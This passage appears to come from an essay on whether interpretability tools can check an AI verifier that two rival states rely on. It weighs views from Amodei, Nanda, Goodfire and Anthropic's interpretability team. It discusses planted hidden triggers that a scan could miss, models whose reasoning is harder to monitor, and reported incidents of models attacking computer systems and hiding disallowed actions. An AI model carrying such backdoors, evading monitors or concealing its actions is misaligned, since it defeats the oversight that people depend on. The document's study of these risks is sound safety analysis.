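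If Amodei is right, states negotiating in the 2030s could ask for far better evidence than today's. But detecting most problems is a goal for a developer looking for its own mistakes, whereas a state that plants a fault would try to make it one that the scan misses. Language models would also have to interpret most of the scan, and a more complete scan would depend on them even more. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and was already using an AI system to identify what they meant. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make those 30 million about 3% of the total.

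Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He still considers interpretability worth the investment as one layer of defence among several. He also objects to the double standard of rejecting behavioural tests because the tests can't give a guarantee, then turning to interpretability without asking whether it can.

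Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, describes Nanda's change of view as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda's reason, which applies directly to hidden triggers, is that to be very confident a model isn't deceptive, people would have to understand so much of it that the rest couldn't contain the deception. He doesn't expect them ever to understand that much.

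This argument is strongest for superintelligent systems. A model that only fills in forms could be much less capable, and so easier to check. But a state could plant a trigger even in a less capable model, and the trigger could easily fit into the part that nobody understands. On Nanda's view, the states should use interpretability alongside inspectors and chip security, and shouldn't sign an agreement that would fail if the audit were wrong.

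In December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations. Linear probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. For a verifier, this suggests using probes for the facts listed in the agreement and autoencoders to look for anything else.

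In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as good at qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means collecting evidence about one suspicious action instead of trying to prove a model safe. South's accusation about "herons" is this kind of evidence. The states have a harder problem because they want to exonerate the verifier before they use it.

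A commenter under Nanda's post doubts that evidence from anything except behaviour could convince others that an AI is deceptive. A rival state would be especially hard to convince, which is a good reason to require that every accusation end in a verdict both states can reproduce.

The interpretability company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, argued in 2026 that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, and that automatically written explanations predicted when neurons would fire. testingthewaters finds the work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models. The average error is also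 the wrong measure for an audit, because a trigger that matters in one record in 10,000 could depend on the activations that Goodfire removed.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically focused on fully understanding how models work, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or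 tried to cover up disallowed actions.

A state shouldn't plan on a complete scan by 2027 when the team that would have to produce it is concentrating on other work. Lindsey doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible, though, and the team's change of focus doesn't show that Amodei will lose his bet. Amodei's recent proposals don't depend on such a scan either. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei now wants laws that require independent testing and auditing, and that give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies.

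The new priorities could still help the two states. Better activation monitoring would let them run probes on every record the verifier reads, instead of relying on one audit before deployment. Better investigations could show why the verifier gave a wrong verdict, but they start only after someone notices an error. A company can then retrain its model, whereas a state might discover that its rival had been breaking the agreement for a year.
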